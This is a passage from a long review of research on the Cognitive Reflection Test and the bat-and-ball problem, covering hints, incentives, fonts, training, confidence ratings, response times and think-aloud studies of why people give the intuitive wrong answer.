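Otero, Salgado and Moscoso (2022), in *Cognitive reflection, cognitive intelligence, and cognitive abilities*, pooled earlier studies, with up to 20,307 people for a single comparison. Intelligence and numerical ability together accounted for 69 percent of the variation in cognitive reflection scores. They found no evidence of a separate reflection factor, a common element in the scores that general intelligence and numerical ability do not explain. The result was much the same for verbal versions of the test, which suggests that removing the arithmetic does not isolate reflection.

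Meyer and colleagues agree that most of a CRT score is ability. After correcting for measurement error, they put the correlation between the CRT and their mathematics test at 0.88, which means that the two share about 77 percent of their variation. The two teams differ over whether the remainder is a separate trait, and the second-chance results are the best reason to think that it is. Resisting a lure can't fully explain the test's connection to good decisions, however, because *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) links higher scores to more rational choices among 249 people in tasks that were not designed to mislead intuition.

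### Taking the test again

Familiarity with the problems could also distort these correlations. *The cognitive reflection test is robust to multiple exposures* (Bialek and Pennycook, 2017) compared people who said they had seen the problems before with people who said they had not, using six datasets with about 2,500 participants. The experienced group solved 55 percent of the problems, and the other group solved 34 percent. Yet scores predicted other measures about as well in both groups, and in the few cases where the difference was significant, they predicted better in the experienced group.

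Estimates of how much prior exposure to the test raises scores are too high when they rely on people's reports of having seen it. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) followed 14,053 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Some workers took the test as many as 25 times. Scores rose by an average of only 0.024 items per exposure, whereas the workers' reports of having seen the test implied a gain of 0.829. People who can solve the problems are more likely to remember having seen them, so comparing those who remember with those who don't partly compares good solvers with poor ones.

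When workers saw a problem they had missed before, without being told of the error, they answered it correctly about 10 percent of the time. The few who improved were mostly people who kept spending time on the test. The people whom Meyer and Attali's team told about their mistakes answered correctly 23 percent of the time. The comparison is rough because the problems and participants differed, but it suggests that seeing a problem again does little to help people who have no reason to doubt their answer.

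*Upon Repeated Reflection* (Woike, 2019) describes a smaller experiment that supports the same conclusion. Raoelison and De Neys gave 62 people 50 variants of the bat-and-ball problem in one session. Thirty-eight were wrong throughout, 14 were right throughout, and only ten improved. In his own studies, however, Woike found signs that Mechanical Turk workers had memorized answers, and a version with new numbers correlated more strongly with his validation measures than the original did. Researchers who use the familiar problems may lose some accuracy, even if the test as a whole still works.

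### Scores and single answers

None of these studies observed whether people checked their answers. *Tell Us What You Really Think* describes the convention of labelling a lured response unreflective and a correct one reflective. But two people can both give the lured answer, 10 cents, when only one of them checked it. Their answers are scored the same, so a correlation between those scores and another test can't show whether either person checked.

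A correct answer can also be wrongly labelled reflective, since people who calculate automatically may never think of the tempting wrong answer. Stupple and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the time 391 students spent on the CRT and their scores, as one would expect if some low scorers try hard and fail.

Correlations also depend on differences between people, so a cause that affects everyone equally does not show up in them. If a warning would have made all of Frederick's respondents check their answers, no correlation in his data could show this, but an experiment that warned a random half of them could.

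## Experiments that prompt people to check their own answers

In experiments, Meyer and Frederick warned some people that the bat-and-ball problem is tricky, told others that 10 cents is wrong, and gave others the correct answer. Their paper, *The formation and revision of intuitions* (2023), covers 59 studies with 72,310 participants, according to the abstract in the blog post *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023).

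Each prompt in this table leaves the solver with less to do than the one above it. The results come from the paper, as quoted in *New results on the bat-and-ball problem*.

| Prompt | What the solver still has to do | People in the experiments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning, such as "Be careful! Many people miss this problem" | Notice the error and find the answer | 3,219 in five studies | From 9 points worse to 17 points better than no warning |
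| "HINT: 10 cents is not the answer" | Find the answer | 7,766 in eight studies | 16 to 23 points better than no hint |
| A request to consider whether the answer could be $5 | Test the answer | 2,002 | 31% correct |
| "The answer is $5," with a request to enter it | Type the number | 1,001 | 77% correct |

### Warnings and hints

The simplest warning, shown in the table, raised the share of people who got the problem right from 13 to 23 percent. Other wordings did somewhat better or worse. The drop of 9 points may be due to chance, since the blog post notes that Meyer and Frederick give no measure of statistical significance.

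The feeling-of-rightness explanation predicts a large gain from a warning, so a gain of only ten points counts against it. But the warning is about people in general, and someone who sees no way to get the problem wrong can believe the warning and still write 10 cents. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray, And Isn't Easy To Overcome*, another blog post on the paper, reports that most people who gave the lure were completely sure of it.

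The hint is a stricter test because people learn from it that their own answer is wrong. In five experiments Meyer and Frederick put it next to the answer blank, and in three they showed it after people had answered and let them revise. The gains were 17 to 23 points when people saw the hint from the start and 16 to 22 points when they saw it afterwards. If people kept 10 cents mainly because they had committed to it, the early hint should have worked better.

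Many people, and in some experiments most, still failed to solve the problem after seeing the hint. A feeling of rightness does not explain these failures well, because the hint had ruled out the answer that felt right. The failures also contradict Frederick's 2005 remark that catching the error amounts to solving the problem.

The other two problems in the test give similar results. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) told 5,325 people, nearly all of them Mechanical Turk workers, that the answers 10 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days were wrong, and let them try again. Only 2,145 (40 percent) then got all three problems right.

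These results favor the skill explanation, but people who are asked to consider $5 no longer have to find the answer themselves. In this version the bat and ball cost $110 together and differ by $100, so a $5 ball and a $105 bat meet both conditions. Carol, who can check an answer but cannot find a better one, should now succeed. The request more than doubled the share of correct answers, but 69 percent of people still got it wrong, far more than a lack of algebra can explain.

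Misreading the question explains this result better. Someone who thinks the bat costs $100 will test $5 by adding it to $100, get $105, and reject it because the total should be $110. Adding $10 gives exactly $110. A person who has misread the question can therefore check both answers carefully and still choose the wrong one. Loose checking could also produce this choice, because both answers would pass and people may keep the one they thought of first.

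### The "careless" and the "hopeless"

Meyer and Frederick use the hint to sort people into three groups. The *reflective* solve the problem without help. The *careless* answer 10 cents but correct themselves when they learn it is wrong, as Ben would. The *hopeless*, like Carol, are unable or unwilling to find the correct answer even with the hint. If 13 percent of a sample solve the problem unaided and the hint adds 20 points, the other 67 percent are hopeless.

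*Intuition Can Lead Us Astray* lists a fourth group, the *stubborn*, who stick with the lure after hearing that it is wrong. According to *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, nearly half of the online participants did so. Weak algebra does not fully explain this behavior, because a person who believed the hint but could not solve the equation could still guess another number.

Some respondents may not have been paying attention. *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless*, a blog post by an economist, suggests that some may have been answering as a joke. The economist would have liked a version that paid for correct answers, but doubts that joking explains the results.

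The version that gives the answer away takes no reasoning, so it roughly measures inattention. The 23 percent who failed it must have missed, ignored or refused the instruction. Meyer and Frederick ran both $5 experiments on Google Consumer Surveys, which showed short questions to people trying to read something else on the web, so many respondents were probably in a hurry.

Even so, most of the 23 percent were not typing at random. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray* reports that 18 percent of respondents entered 10, so only about 5 percent gave any other wrong answer. A person who read the problem, thought of 10 and never reached the last line would enter 10.

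If the same 23 percent would also have ignored the request to consider $5, they would make up a third of the 69 percent who got that version wrong. The rest of those who got it wrong, 46 percent of all respondents, would have read the suggestion and rejected it. This estimate is rough, because people may skip a suggestion more readily than an instruction, but it suggests that inattention accounts for a substantial minority of the errors.

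Inattention is also unlikely to be the main cause. Two of the hint experiments used pencil and paper and one took place in a laboratory, yet the gains from the hint all fell between 16 and 23 points. If the hint failed online mainly because people did not read it, it should have helped much more in the other settings. The comparison is imperfect because groups that make fewer errors to begin with have less room to improve.

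Meyer described a more telling experiment in CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*. The researchers told one group that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10. They asked another group to work out both prices from the bat-and-ball problem, and most of that group arrived at the same figures. They then asked everyone whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone who had been given the prices made the mistake of saying yes, but three-quarters of the people who had come up with those prices themselves tried to argue that the difference was $100.

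Inattention should have produced similar errors in both groups. An inability to subtract 10 from 100 cannot explain the difference either, because the group that received the prices had no trouble with it. But the people who worked out the prices had also just read that the bat cost $100 more than the ball, and some may have repeated this statement instead of subtracting. If so, even a direct request to compare the two prices did not get them to subtract, perhaps because they thought they already knew the result.

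Based on the bat-and-ball results, Meyer predicts that people will be just as stubborn about loan interest. Someone who borrows $100 and repays $10 a month for a year pays $120 in total, which looks like 20 percent interest. But the borrower has the full $100 for only a month, and the effective annual rate is 41.3 percent. Meyer expects people to keep answering 20 percent even after someone points out that the borrower repays most of the loan well before the end of the year.

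### Making the lure fit badly

Meyer and Frederick got a larger improvement by changing the numbers. Suppose the bat and ball still cost 110 cents together, but the bat costs *D* cents more than the ball. People who subtract the difference from the total get a lure of 110 − *D* for the ball, which leaves *D* for the bat. The two conditions then come out as follows:

- Total: (110 − *D*) + *D* = 110. This condition always holds.
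- Difference: *D* − (110 − *D*) = 2*D* − 110. It should be *D*, so the lure misses by *D* − (2*D* − 110) = 110 − *D*.

The miss is always the same size as the lure, and both grow as the required difference shrinks. These examples, in cents, show how quickly the fit gets worse:

| Required difference | Lure for the ball | Price left for the bat | Actual difference | Miss | Correct price of the ball |
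|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 5 |
| 80 | 30 | 80 | 50 | 30 | 15 |
| 60 | 50 | 60 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 40 | 70 | 40 | −30 | 70 | 35 |

When the required difference is 100 cents, the lure gives a difference that is a tenth too small. At 60 cents, the difference is five-sixths too small, because under the lure the bat and ball cost nearly the same. At 40 cents, the lure makes the ball cost more than the bat, so people can see that it is wrong without subtracting. A check loose enough to accept the lure in the top row should still reject it in the bottom row.

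As the price difference shrank, people slowed down and the share of correct answers rose from 14 to 57 percent. This is the best evidence for loose checking. The slowdown is part of that evidence because people who notice that an answer fits badly should stop to think again.

The result counts against misreading as the only cause, because the lure correctly answers the misread question at every price difference. A strong dislike of effort does not predict the improvement either, because subtraction is still the easiest way to get an answer. Both explanations could still hold if a strange enough answer sends people back to the wording, but then people would be doing at least a rough check.

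If accuracy rises only because the total no longer splits conveniently into $1.00 and 10 cents, it should jump as soon as the difference is no longer $1.00 and then level off. If the cause is loose checking, accuracy should rise more steadily as the fit gets worse. The two endpoints, 14 and 57 percent, are consistent with either pattern, so both causes may be at work.

The gain of 43 points is about twice what people gained from hearing that 10 cents was wrong. This may be because people who hear the hint still have to work out which condition the answer breaks, while this is obvious when their answer makes the ball cost more than the bat. Meyer told CUHK Business School that the only way to stop people from giving the lure was to change the question so that the easy calculation no longer gave a plausible answer. Even then, 43 percent of people got the problem wrong, so loose checking cannot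 be the only cause of errors.

People can give better answers without checking them better, as a problem about smokers shows. *Intuition Can Lead Us Astray* gives two versions of the problem from Meyer and Frederick's paper. In one, 1 in 10 men and 1 in 30 women smoke, and people have to say what fraction of the whole population smokes. Only 7 percent solved it. People tend to average 10 and 30 and answer 1 in 20, but that would be the rate if no women smoked. With equal numbers of men and women, the correct answer is 1 in 15, because 30 men and 30 women would include four smokers, three men and one woman.

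The other version states the same rate for men as 3 in 30, and 49 percent solved it. Averaging 3 and 1 gives 2 in 30, or 1 in 15, so the easy calculation is now correct and people did not have to check anything to benefit from the change. In the bat-and-ball problem, by contrast, subtraction gives the wrong price at every difference in the table, so people have to reject or avoid the easy answer to do better.

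### Paying for correct answers

The experiments with prompts do not show whether people would check their answers if they had more to gain. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) by offering 1,236 students in Nairobi up to 13,000 Kenyan shillings, or about $130, for a correct answer. The median student's income was 12,000 shillings a month.

Each student answered questions on two of four well-known biases. Enke and colleagues measured one of the four with two CRT problems. One was the bat and ball problem, and the other was to work out how long ten nurses need to measure the blood pressure of ten patients if five nurses need five minutes for five patients. Each student answered the questions on one bias without a bonus. For the other bias, the researchers randomly assigned whole sessions to either a standard bonus of 130 shillings or the large bonus.

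Students answered 38 percent of the CRT problems correctly with the standard bonus and about 48 percent with the large one. They also spent longer on each problem with the large bonus, an average of 213 seconds instead of 157. Without a bonus they got 34 percent right, which was not significantly different from the result with the standard bonus. However, the unpaid questions always came first, so order could have affected that comparison.

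The ten-point gain partly supports the effort explanation, since some students evidently could do better when they had a good reason to. But 52 percent of the answers were still wrong with more than a month's income at stake. The experiment was large enough to rule out a gain of more than 18 points with 95 percent confidence. If dislike of effort were the main reason for the errors, multiplying the bonus by 100 should have reduced them much more.

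These figures are even harder to reconcile with the idea that people don't check because checking isn't worth the time. On that account, people check when *p* × *d* × *L* exceeds *c*. If a student earns the median income of 12,000 shillings for 160 hours of work, an hour is worth 75 shillings and a 20-second check costs about 0.42 shillings. Enke's team paid for one of the two answers, chosen at random, so an error on either one cost an average of 65 shillings with the standard bonus. If a check has a 0.8 chance of repairing an error, it is worthwhile when the chance of being wrong exceeds 0.42 / (0.8 × 65), or about 0.8 percent. With the large bonus, the threshold falls to 0.008 percent.

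Students who had even slight doubts should therefore have checked their answers for the standard bonus, and almost all of them for the large one. The explanation holds only if they saw almost no chance of error or if their checks rarely corrected one. The students were very confident, rating their CRT answers at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, and the size of the bonus made little difference to their confidence. This fits the feeling-of-rightness explanation.

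With the large bonus, students also spent more time on the questions testing other biases, but they did not do significantly better. One of these questions was a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Enke and colleagues conclude that such tasks require "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort. They suggest that money helped on the CRT because its tempting answers are relatively easy to disprove.

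Enke's team asked 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students to predict the results. On average, the forecasters overestimated the effect of money. They predicted a 25 percent improvement from no bonus to the standard one and another 25 percent from the standard bonus to the large one.

Enke's students did not learn whether their answers were right, so payment might do more for people who find out they are making mistakes. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave later found a larger gain when they combined incentives with feedback in experiments with an AI assistant.

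Encouraging people to take longer seems to help even less than paying them. Meyer told CUHK Business School that such encouragement has little effect on the share of people who solve the bat-and-ball problem, but that time pressure greatly reduces it. Many of the people who solve the problem therefore seem to need to deliberate.

### Hard-to-read print

Researchers have also tried to make people think harder by making the problems harder to read. In a 2007 experiment by Alter and colleagues, the 20 Princeton students who read the test in small, pale gray italics solved an average of 2.45 of the three problems, compared with 1.90 for the 20 who read it in ordinary black type. The researchers believed that people mistook the difficulty of reading for the difficulty of the problems and so thought more carefully.

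In a 2015 paper, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues pooled the original font experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it, for a total of 7,367 participants. The average score was 1.43 with normal print and 1.42 with hard-to-read print. The data were consistent with hard-to-read print lowering scores by up to 0.06 problems or raising them by up to 0.05, so any benefit must be tiny.

They also found that the original result came entirely from the widget problem. Sixteen of the 20 students with the pale type solved it, but only four of the 20 with normal type did. On the bat and ball, the pale-type group did slightly worse, at 75 percent against 80 percent. In another sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved the widget problem. If the normal-type group had matched that rate, the difference between the two groups' total scores would not have been statistically significant.

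Alter and two of his colleagues replied that hard-to-read print might help only people who could benefit from more thought. Meyer's team tested this on the 2,145 people who could solve all three problems after the hints. Before the hints, those with normal print had averaged 2.46 correct answers and those with hard-to-read print 2.45, so hard-to-read print did not help even these people.

People took slightly longer with the harder print, about 53 seconds instead of 50, but this could just be reading time. Thompson and colleagues found no drop in confidence. This limits what we can conclude from the result about the feeling of rightness, since subtracting $1.00 from $1.10 is just as easy in gray italics, and the answer may feel just as right. The result is evidence against the narrower idea that a general sense of difficulty makes people check. It also doesn't support the hope that slower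 reading will draw attention to the words "more than the ball."

The original finding still influences advice about AI. In *The study that just won't die*, Collins (2025) quotes a recent *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends harder-to-read type in AI transcription tools so that users will find and correct more errors. He traces the claim to the 2007 experiment and notes that Many Labs 2, a large replication project, also failed to reproduce Alter's related result on logic problems. These failures remove the main evidence for the advice, but they do not prove it wrong, because correcting a transcript is a different task from solving a CRT problem.

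### Feedback and training

In *You're wrong!*, Janssen, Raoelison and de Neys (2020) tested whether people learn to doubt the lure if they keep hearing that they are wrong. They gave people 15 versions of the bat-and-ball problem and 15 control problems, spread over three blocks. In the middle block, half of the participants learned whether their answers were right. In both studies, this feedback had no significant effect on average beyond that of seeing more problems.

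This result also counts against the feeling-of-rightness explanation, since being told repeatedly that they were wrong should make people less sure of their next answer. The hint did help, but people who received it could retry the same problem with 10 cents ruled out. Janssen's participants had to apply the lesson to new numbers, which meant recognizing that their method was wrong. Feedback that only marks answers right or wrong does not explain what to do instead.

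A short explanation works much better. In *From bias to sound intuiting*, Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021) first tested one on 123 people online, excluding 19 who already knew the bat-and-ball problem and solved it. Of the other 104, 21 percent answered the original problem correctly. All 104 then read a few sentences showing why 10 cents is wrong and 5 cents is right, without algebra or a shortcut such as "halve your first answer."

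The participants then solved a problem about a banana and an apple that cost $1.40 together, with the banana costing $1.00 more. This time 68 percent gave the correct price for the apple, 20 cents. After a second explanation, they had only seconds to read a problem about pens and pencils and 2.5 seconds to choose from four options. Of those who answered in time, 54 percent were right, compared with 25 percent of the same people on the original problem.

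This trial had no untrained group, so practice alone could have contributed to the gains. In two further studies, each with 99 participants, Boissin and colleagues randomly assigned people to training or to an untrained control group. Participants gave an initial answer under time pressure while keeping something in memory, then a final answer with no time limit. After training, most people's initial answers were already correct. The effect was still present when the researchers retested participants in the second study two months later.

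The training worked in a few sentences, which cannot teach much arithmetic, so difficulty with arithmetic is unlikely to be why most people fail. More likely, they misunderstand the problem, which supports the misreading explanation and a narrow version of the skill explanation. After reading why 5 cents is correct, 68 percent of people solved a new problem, but only 31 percent of Meyer and Frederick's respondents gave the correct answer when asked to consider it. The samples differed, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

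Trained people may not be checking their answers more. If the correct answer now comes to mind first, they have no lure to reject. Some may also have learned a shortcut that the explanation left out. The correct answers to the first two problems were half the lures (5 instead of 10, and 20 instead of 40), and anyone who noticed this could solve the third by halving its lure, 50.

Control problems can show whether trained participants have only learned to halve the first answer that comes to mind. *Adieu Bias*, a later study of training with French speakers, included problems about quantities instead of prices. In one, a park contains 140 adults and children, with 100 more adults than children, so the lure is 40 children and the correct answer is 20. The control problems drop the words "more than", so the first answer that comes to mind is correct and halving it gives a wrong one. To find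 out whether training makes people more likely to check in general, researchers would need to give the trained participants problems with a different kind of lure, such as the widget or lily pad problems.

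## Confidence, response times and thinking aloud during the test

A final answer doesn't show whether the person checked it, so researchers have tried to record what happens before people settle on an answer. They ask people how sure they are, have them answer the same problem twice, time them, or have them think aloud.

### Confidence in the lure

De Neys, Rossi and Houdé (2013) tested whether people who answer 10 cents sense that something is wrong. A single confidence rating can't show this, because someone who is 80 percent sure of 10 cents may be 80 percent sure of every sum. So the researchers also gave each participant the magazine and banana problem, a control without the words "more than".

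People who are less sure of the answer "10 cents" than of their answer to the control problem have registered some difference between the two problems. Psychologists call this *conflict detection* and also look for it in slower answers and in brain activity.

The participants, 248 psychology students, answered both problems in random order and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100 percent. Almost all (98 percent) solved the control problem, but only 21 percent solved the bat-and-ball problem, and nearly all the others gave the lure. Those who gave the lure were less sure of it than of their control answer. Setting aside differences in how confident people are in general, the change of problem accounted for 23 percent of the variation in their ratings.

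Machalani, Gallant and colleagues, in *Substitution Sensitivity and the Bat-and-Ball Problem*, repeated the experiment with 264 students at McGill University, changing the bat and ball to a pencil and an eraser. Many more of these students (50 percent) found the correct answer, perhaps because some had met such problems while preparing for graduate admission tests. But the 44 percent who gave the lure were again less sure of it than of their control answer. Their result, *F*(1, 114) = 31.62, gives almost the same effect size as the original:

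31.62 / (31.62 + 114) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percent of the variation.

The same figures imply that the average drop was about half the standard deviation of the individual drops. If the drops followed a bell curve, about 30 percent of the students who gave the lure would have been at least as sure of it as of the control answer. This is only a rough estimate because ratings cannot go above 100, but it helps explain how confidence can fall on average despite reports that most people who give the lure are completely sure of it. Raoelison and De Neys (2019) also note in *Do we de-bias ourselves?* that several studies found no sign of conflict detection in some of the people who gave the lure.

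These results count against the idea that everyone who misreads the question does so without noticing. Hoover and Healy (2019), in *The Bat-and-Ball Problem*, also argue that the error is conscious. Critics reply that the two problems differ in more than the lure. The control problem is easier to read and takes less calculation, so people may be less sure of their answer when the wording is harder. But the McGill students who solved the bat-and-ball problem had read the same harder wording, and their confidence hardly differed between the two problems. This is some evidence against the critics, though those students also had good reason to be sure, because they had found an answer that met both conditions.

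Lower confidence also doesn't mean that people know what is wrong. Carol, who has worked out that the difference is only 90 cents, should have almost no confidence in her answer. Someone whose confidence falls from 95 to 85 percent may have noticed only an odd phrase. Bago, Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Second-guess*, likewise claim only that the earlier evidence shows people can often detect that their answer is questionable. A second guess would be more informative than a confidence rating. Someone who had noticed that the prices add up to $1.20 would guess less than 10 cents, while someone who was only vaguely uneasy would have no reason to guess lower rather than higher.

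Whether people feel any doubt seems to depend on whether they grasp the rule they are breaking. Brisson, Schaeken and colleagues (2018), in *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity*, timed people on short logical arguments. When people wrongly rejected a valid argument because they didn't believe its conclusion, they took 2 to 3 seconds longer than on comparable arguments in which logic and belief agreed. But many accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions, such as "All dogs have legs; Labradors have legs; therefore Labradors are dogs." They made these errors about a second faster than they answered the comparable arguments, so their response times showed no sign of doubt. This fits Stanovich's view that nothing conflicts with the first answer when a person has not learned the relevant rule.

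### Answering the same problem twice

Confidence ratings come after people have answered, so they can't show which answer came first. For that, De Neys's group uses a *two-response* method, which asks for a quick first answer and then a considered one. Raoelison and De Neys used it with problems like this one: a building has 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats, so how many cats are there? The lure is 40 and the correct answer is 20. Each problem went as follows:

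1. The first sentence appears on the screen for two seconds.
2. A grid with four crosses appears for two seconds, and the participant has to remember where they are.
3. The full problem appears with four possible answers, here 40, 60, 10 and 20. The participant has five seconds to choose the first answer that comes to mind.
4. The participant picks out the remembered grid from four grids.
5. The problem appears again, and the participant takes as long as needed to give a final answer.

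Five seconds is about the time it takes to read the problem, and remembering the grid uses some of the memory needed to solve it. The researchers discarded trials in which people missed the deadline or chose the wrong grid, since people may have spent those trials thinking about the problem.

If people solve the bat-and-ball problem by noticing that the lure is wrong, as Ann does, their first answer should be wrong and their final answer right. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, challenged this account with seven studies of the problem. According to *Tell Us What You Really Think*, two-response research has found that 67 percent of people who were right after deliberating had already been right under time pressure or mental load. If 20 people in 100 solve a problem, about 13 of them were right from the start and seven corrected themselves. The other 80 were wrong even with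 unlimited time.

The long series of problems in Raoelison and De Neys's experiment complicates this result. Of the 14 participants who were right throughout, only five also got the first problem right under the deadline. The other nine gave the right answer straight away after correcting themselves once or twice. The ten people who improved followed a similar course. They typically found the solution while answering without a time limit, always before the twentieth problem, and then applied it within five seconds on the next one.

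A person who corrects the first answer and gets the next 49 right immediately has 50 correct final answers, 49 of which (98 percent) count as intuitive, even though the person needed deliberation to find the method. The share of correct answers that are intuitive therefore depends heavily on how many problems people have already solved. On a first encounter, only 36 percent of the 14 people were right immediately, compared with the 67 percent reported elsewhere, but 14 people are too few for a good estimate of this share.

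The quick correct answers were probably not lucky guesses. People choosing at random would often have picked one of the two options that were neither correct nor the lure, but about 95 percent of wrong first answers were the lure on both the first and the last problem. People also weren't halving every number that came to mind, because 97 percent of first answers to the control problems were correct. So those who learned the solution must have noticed within a few seconds whether the problem included the words "more than". Prior knowledge may have helped, since 17 of the 62 participants said they had seen the bat-and-ball problem before and could solve it, but the researchers reached the same conclusions when they excluded these people.

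People who kept giving the lure showed weaker signs of doubt as the test went on. On the first problem, people took an average of 0.69 seconds longer to settle on a wrong final answer than on a correct answer to a control problem. By the last problem, the gap was 0.36 seconds. For first answers, the gap fell from 0.32 seconds to almost nothing. The times varied so much that this is only weak evidence, but people may grow used to a wrong answer if giving it has no consequences.

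People who are right immediately tend to score higher on tests of cognitive ability. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) found that ability had a correlation of 0.44 with correct first answers, but only 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer. One explanation is the automatic knowledge at the top of Stanovich's scale. In *Mindware Instantiation as a Predictor of Logical Intuitions in Cognitive Reflection Test*, Burič and Konrádová also describe such knowledge as a source of correct first answers.

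The two-response method can't show what people do in those five seconds. A quick solver might do a subtraction while remembering four crosses, and the list of options might help someone recognize an answer they would not have produced. The method also can't distinguish Ben from Carol, because both would choose the lure twice.

### How right the first answer feels

In *Intuition, reason, and metacognition* (2011), Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook asked people to give a quick first answer to logic and probability problems, rate how right it felt, and then reconsider for as long as they liked. When people felt less sure of their first answer, they spent longer rethinking it and changed it more often. Quicker first answers also tended to feel more right.

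The feeling-of-rightness explanation predicts this result, but Thompson and her colleagues measured the feeling instead of controlling it. A difficult problem may make people less sure and also take longer to think through, so the feeling may not cause the extra thought. Rating the feeling may also have drawn people's attention to doubts they would otherwise have ignored.

More rethinking doesn't guarantee a better answer. A person who doubts the answer of 10 cents but has misread the question may spend a minute confirming it.

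### How long people take

Response times are easy to record without interrupting anyone. In *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016) gave 158 students in Cologne several problems with lures, and matched versions in which the lure was absent or correct. One problem is about a man who buys a pig for 60 euros, sells it for 70, buys it back for 80 and sells it for 90. The lure is a profit of 10 euros, but he makes 10 on each sale, so the correct answer is 20. If he buys the pig back for 70 euros instead, the method that produces the lure gives the correct profit of 30 euros.

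| Problem | Change in the matched version | Median time, original | Median time, matched | Correct, original | Correct, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcard and pen (as bat and ball) | "More than" removed, so the lure is correct | 29.1 s | 17.3 s | 58% | 100% |
| Machines making tires (as widgets) | Numbers no longer suggest a pattern | 21.6 s | 37.2 s | 72% | 78% |
| Buying and selling an animal | Lure is correct | 33.7 s | 28.9 s | 56% | 73% |
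| A fall of 50% followed by a rise | Larger rise, so the lure is correct | 36.0 s | 33.2 s | 82% | 94% |

The 12-second difference in the top row includes the 58 percent who found the correct answer and may have needed the extra time for algebra, so it is not necessarily evidence of doubt. To find out whether the others had doubts, a researcher has to compare how long they took to give the lure answer with how long they took on the control problem.

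The machine problem gave the opposite result. In its matched version, 60 machines take 100 minutes to make 60 bricks, and students had to say how long 100 machines would take to make 100. Without an obvious pattern to complete, they took about 15 seconds longer but did not do significantly better. The lure evidently saved them time, as the effort explanation predicts, but removing it didn't help those who lacked the method find the answer.

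Across the problems with lures, students who gave the lure took about 18 percent longer than students who were right, even after allowing for numeracy and for how many of the problems they already knew. If most errors came from people who accepted the first answer they thought of, these students should have been faster. The result adds to the evidence from Stupple and colleagues, who found a weak link between time and scores. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues warn that this comparison is between different people. Those who err may think more slowly in general, and one response to one problem can't show whether a person took longer than usual.

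Response time is also weak evidence of what a person was doing. Carol spends part of her 30 seconds finding that the difference is wrong, but someone else might spend 30 seconds rereading the first sentence.

### Thinking aloud

Researchers can learn more by recording people as they think aloud. They ask people to say what they are thinking but not to explain it, because asking for an explanation may lead them to invent a justification. Szaszi, Szollosi and colleagues (2017) used this method with the original CRT in *The cognitive reflection test revisited*. In 77 percent of the cases where people answered correctly, they began with the correct answer or a line of thought that led to it. Of those who answered incorrectly, 39 percent had reflected on their first response.

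The second figure contradicts Kahneman's conclusion that people who answer 10 cents have clearly not checked. Reflection may only mean hesitating over an answer, so some of these people may not have checked it against the problem's conditions. But their errors can't all come from an unwillingness to think, and Szaszi and colleagues name missing knowledge as a prominent cause.

Their two figures also show how often reflection fails. If *a* is the share of answers that are correct, then at most 0.23 × *a* of all answers are ones that people got right after a wrong start, and 0.39 × (1 − *a*) are ones that they reflected on and still got wrong. These are equal when

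0.23 × *a* = 0.39 × (1 − *a*), or *a* ≈ 0.63.

Unsuccessful reflection is therefore more common than successful correction unless people solve more than 63 percent of the problems. Frederick's respondents solved about 41 percent. Applying one study's figures to another sample is risky, but if they hold, many people who think again don't benefit from it.

Reflection and correct answers correlate more closely on the verbal test. For *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Nick Byrd and colleagues recorded people answering ten questions such as the one about overtaking the runner in second place. They randomly assigned 99 people on a university campus to think aloud or work silently, and found no effect of thinking aloud on scores. Another 102 people thought aloud online. Raters judged whether each person reconsidered their first response and whether they gave a reason for or against any response.

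Most people who gave a correct answer had reflected, and most who gave the lure had not. The exceptions made up 19 to 31 percent of responses, compared with 39 to 77 percent in the earlier work on the mathematical test. The difference may arise because someone who knows algebra can start the bat-and-ball problem with an equation and never think of the lure. The runner question has no standard method to start from, so "first place" comes to mind before anything else.

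The raters agreed only moderately about what counted as reflection. Some participants already knew the questions, including one who had seen them on TikTok, and someone who remembers an answer will sound unreflective. Others may do a quick subtraction without mentioning it. The share of people who reach the right answer without reflecting is therefore probably lower than the share who reach it without reflecting aloud.

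Adding a fourth hypothetical person, Dan, who has practiced such problems and thinks of 5 cents at once, makes the differences between the methods clearer:

| What researchers record | Ann catches the lure and finds 5 | Ben never checks | Carol finds the error but keeps 10 | Dan thinks of 5 at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, compared with a control problem | About equal | Equal, or a little lower | Much lower | About equal |
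| Quick answer, then final answer | Wrong, then right | Wrong both times | Wrong both times | Right both times |
| Time taken | Long | Short | Long | Short |
| Thoughts said aloud | "10," then a subtraction, then "5" | "10" | "10," then a subtraction, then "10" | "5" |

Only the spoken thoughts separate all four, and only if people say everything they think. Someone who misreads the question and checks 10 cents against that misreading would be hard to classify by any of these methods, because they would sound careful, take a while, and be as sure as Ben.

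### Are most correct answers intuitive?

Psychologists agree that people like Dan exist but disagree about how common they are. In *Advancing theorizing about fast and slow thinking*, De Neys (2023) criticizes the assumption that some answers can come only from deliberation. On his view, a person who solves the bat-and-ball problem may have had the right intuition all along, and a person who gets it wrong may have done so for some reason other than failing to stop and correct a first answer.

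Meyer and Frederick accept that some people answer correctly without reflecting, but they are not persuaded that most correct answers arise this way, according to Byrd's account of an appendix to their 2023 paper in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*. In Byrd's own recordings, about 20 to 80 percent of correct answers came without reflection, with the higher rates on the bat-and-ball problem. He adds that it is unclear whether the people who gave these answers solve the equation quickly or use a shortcut.

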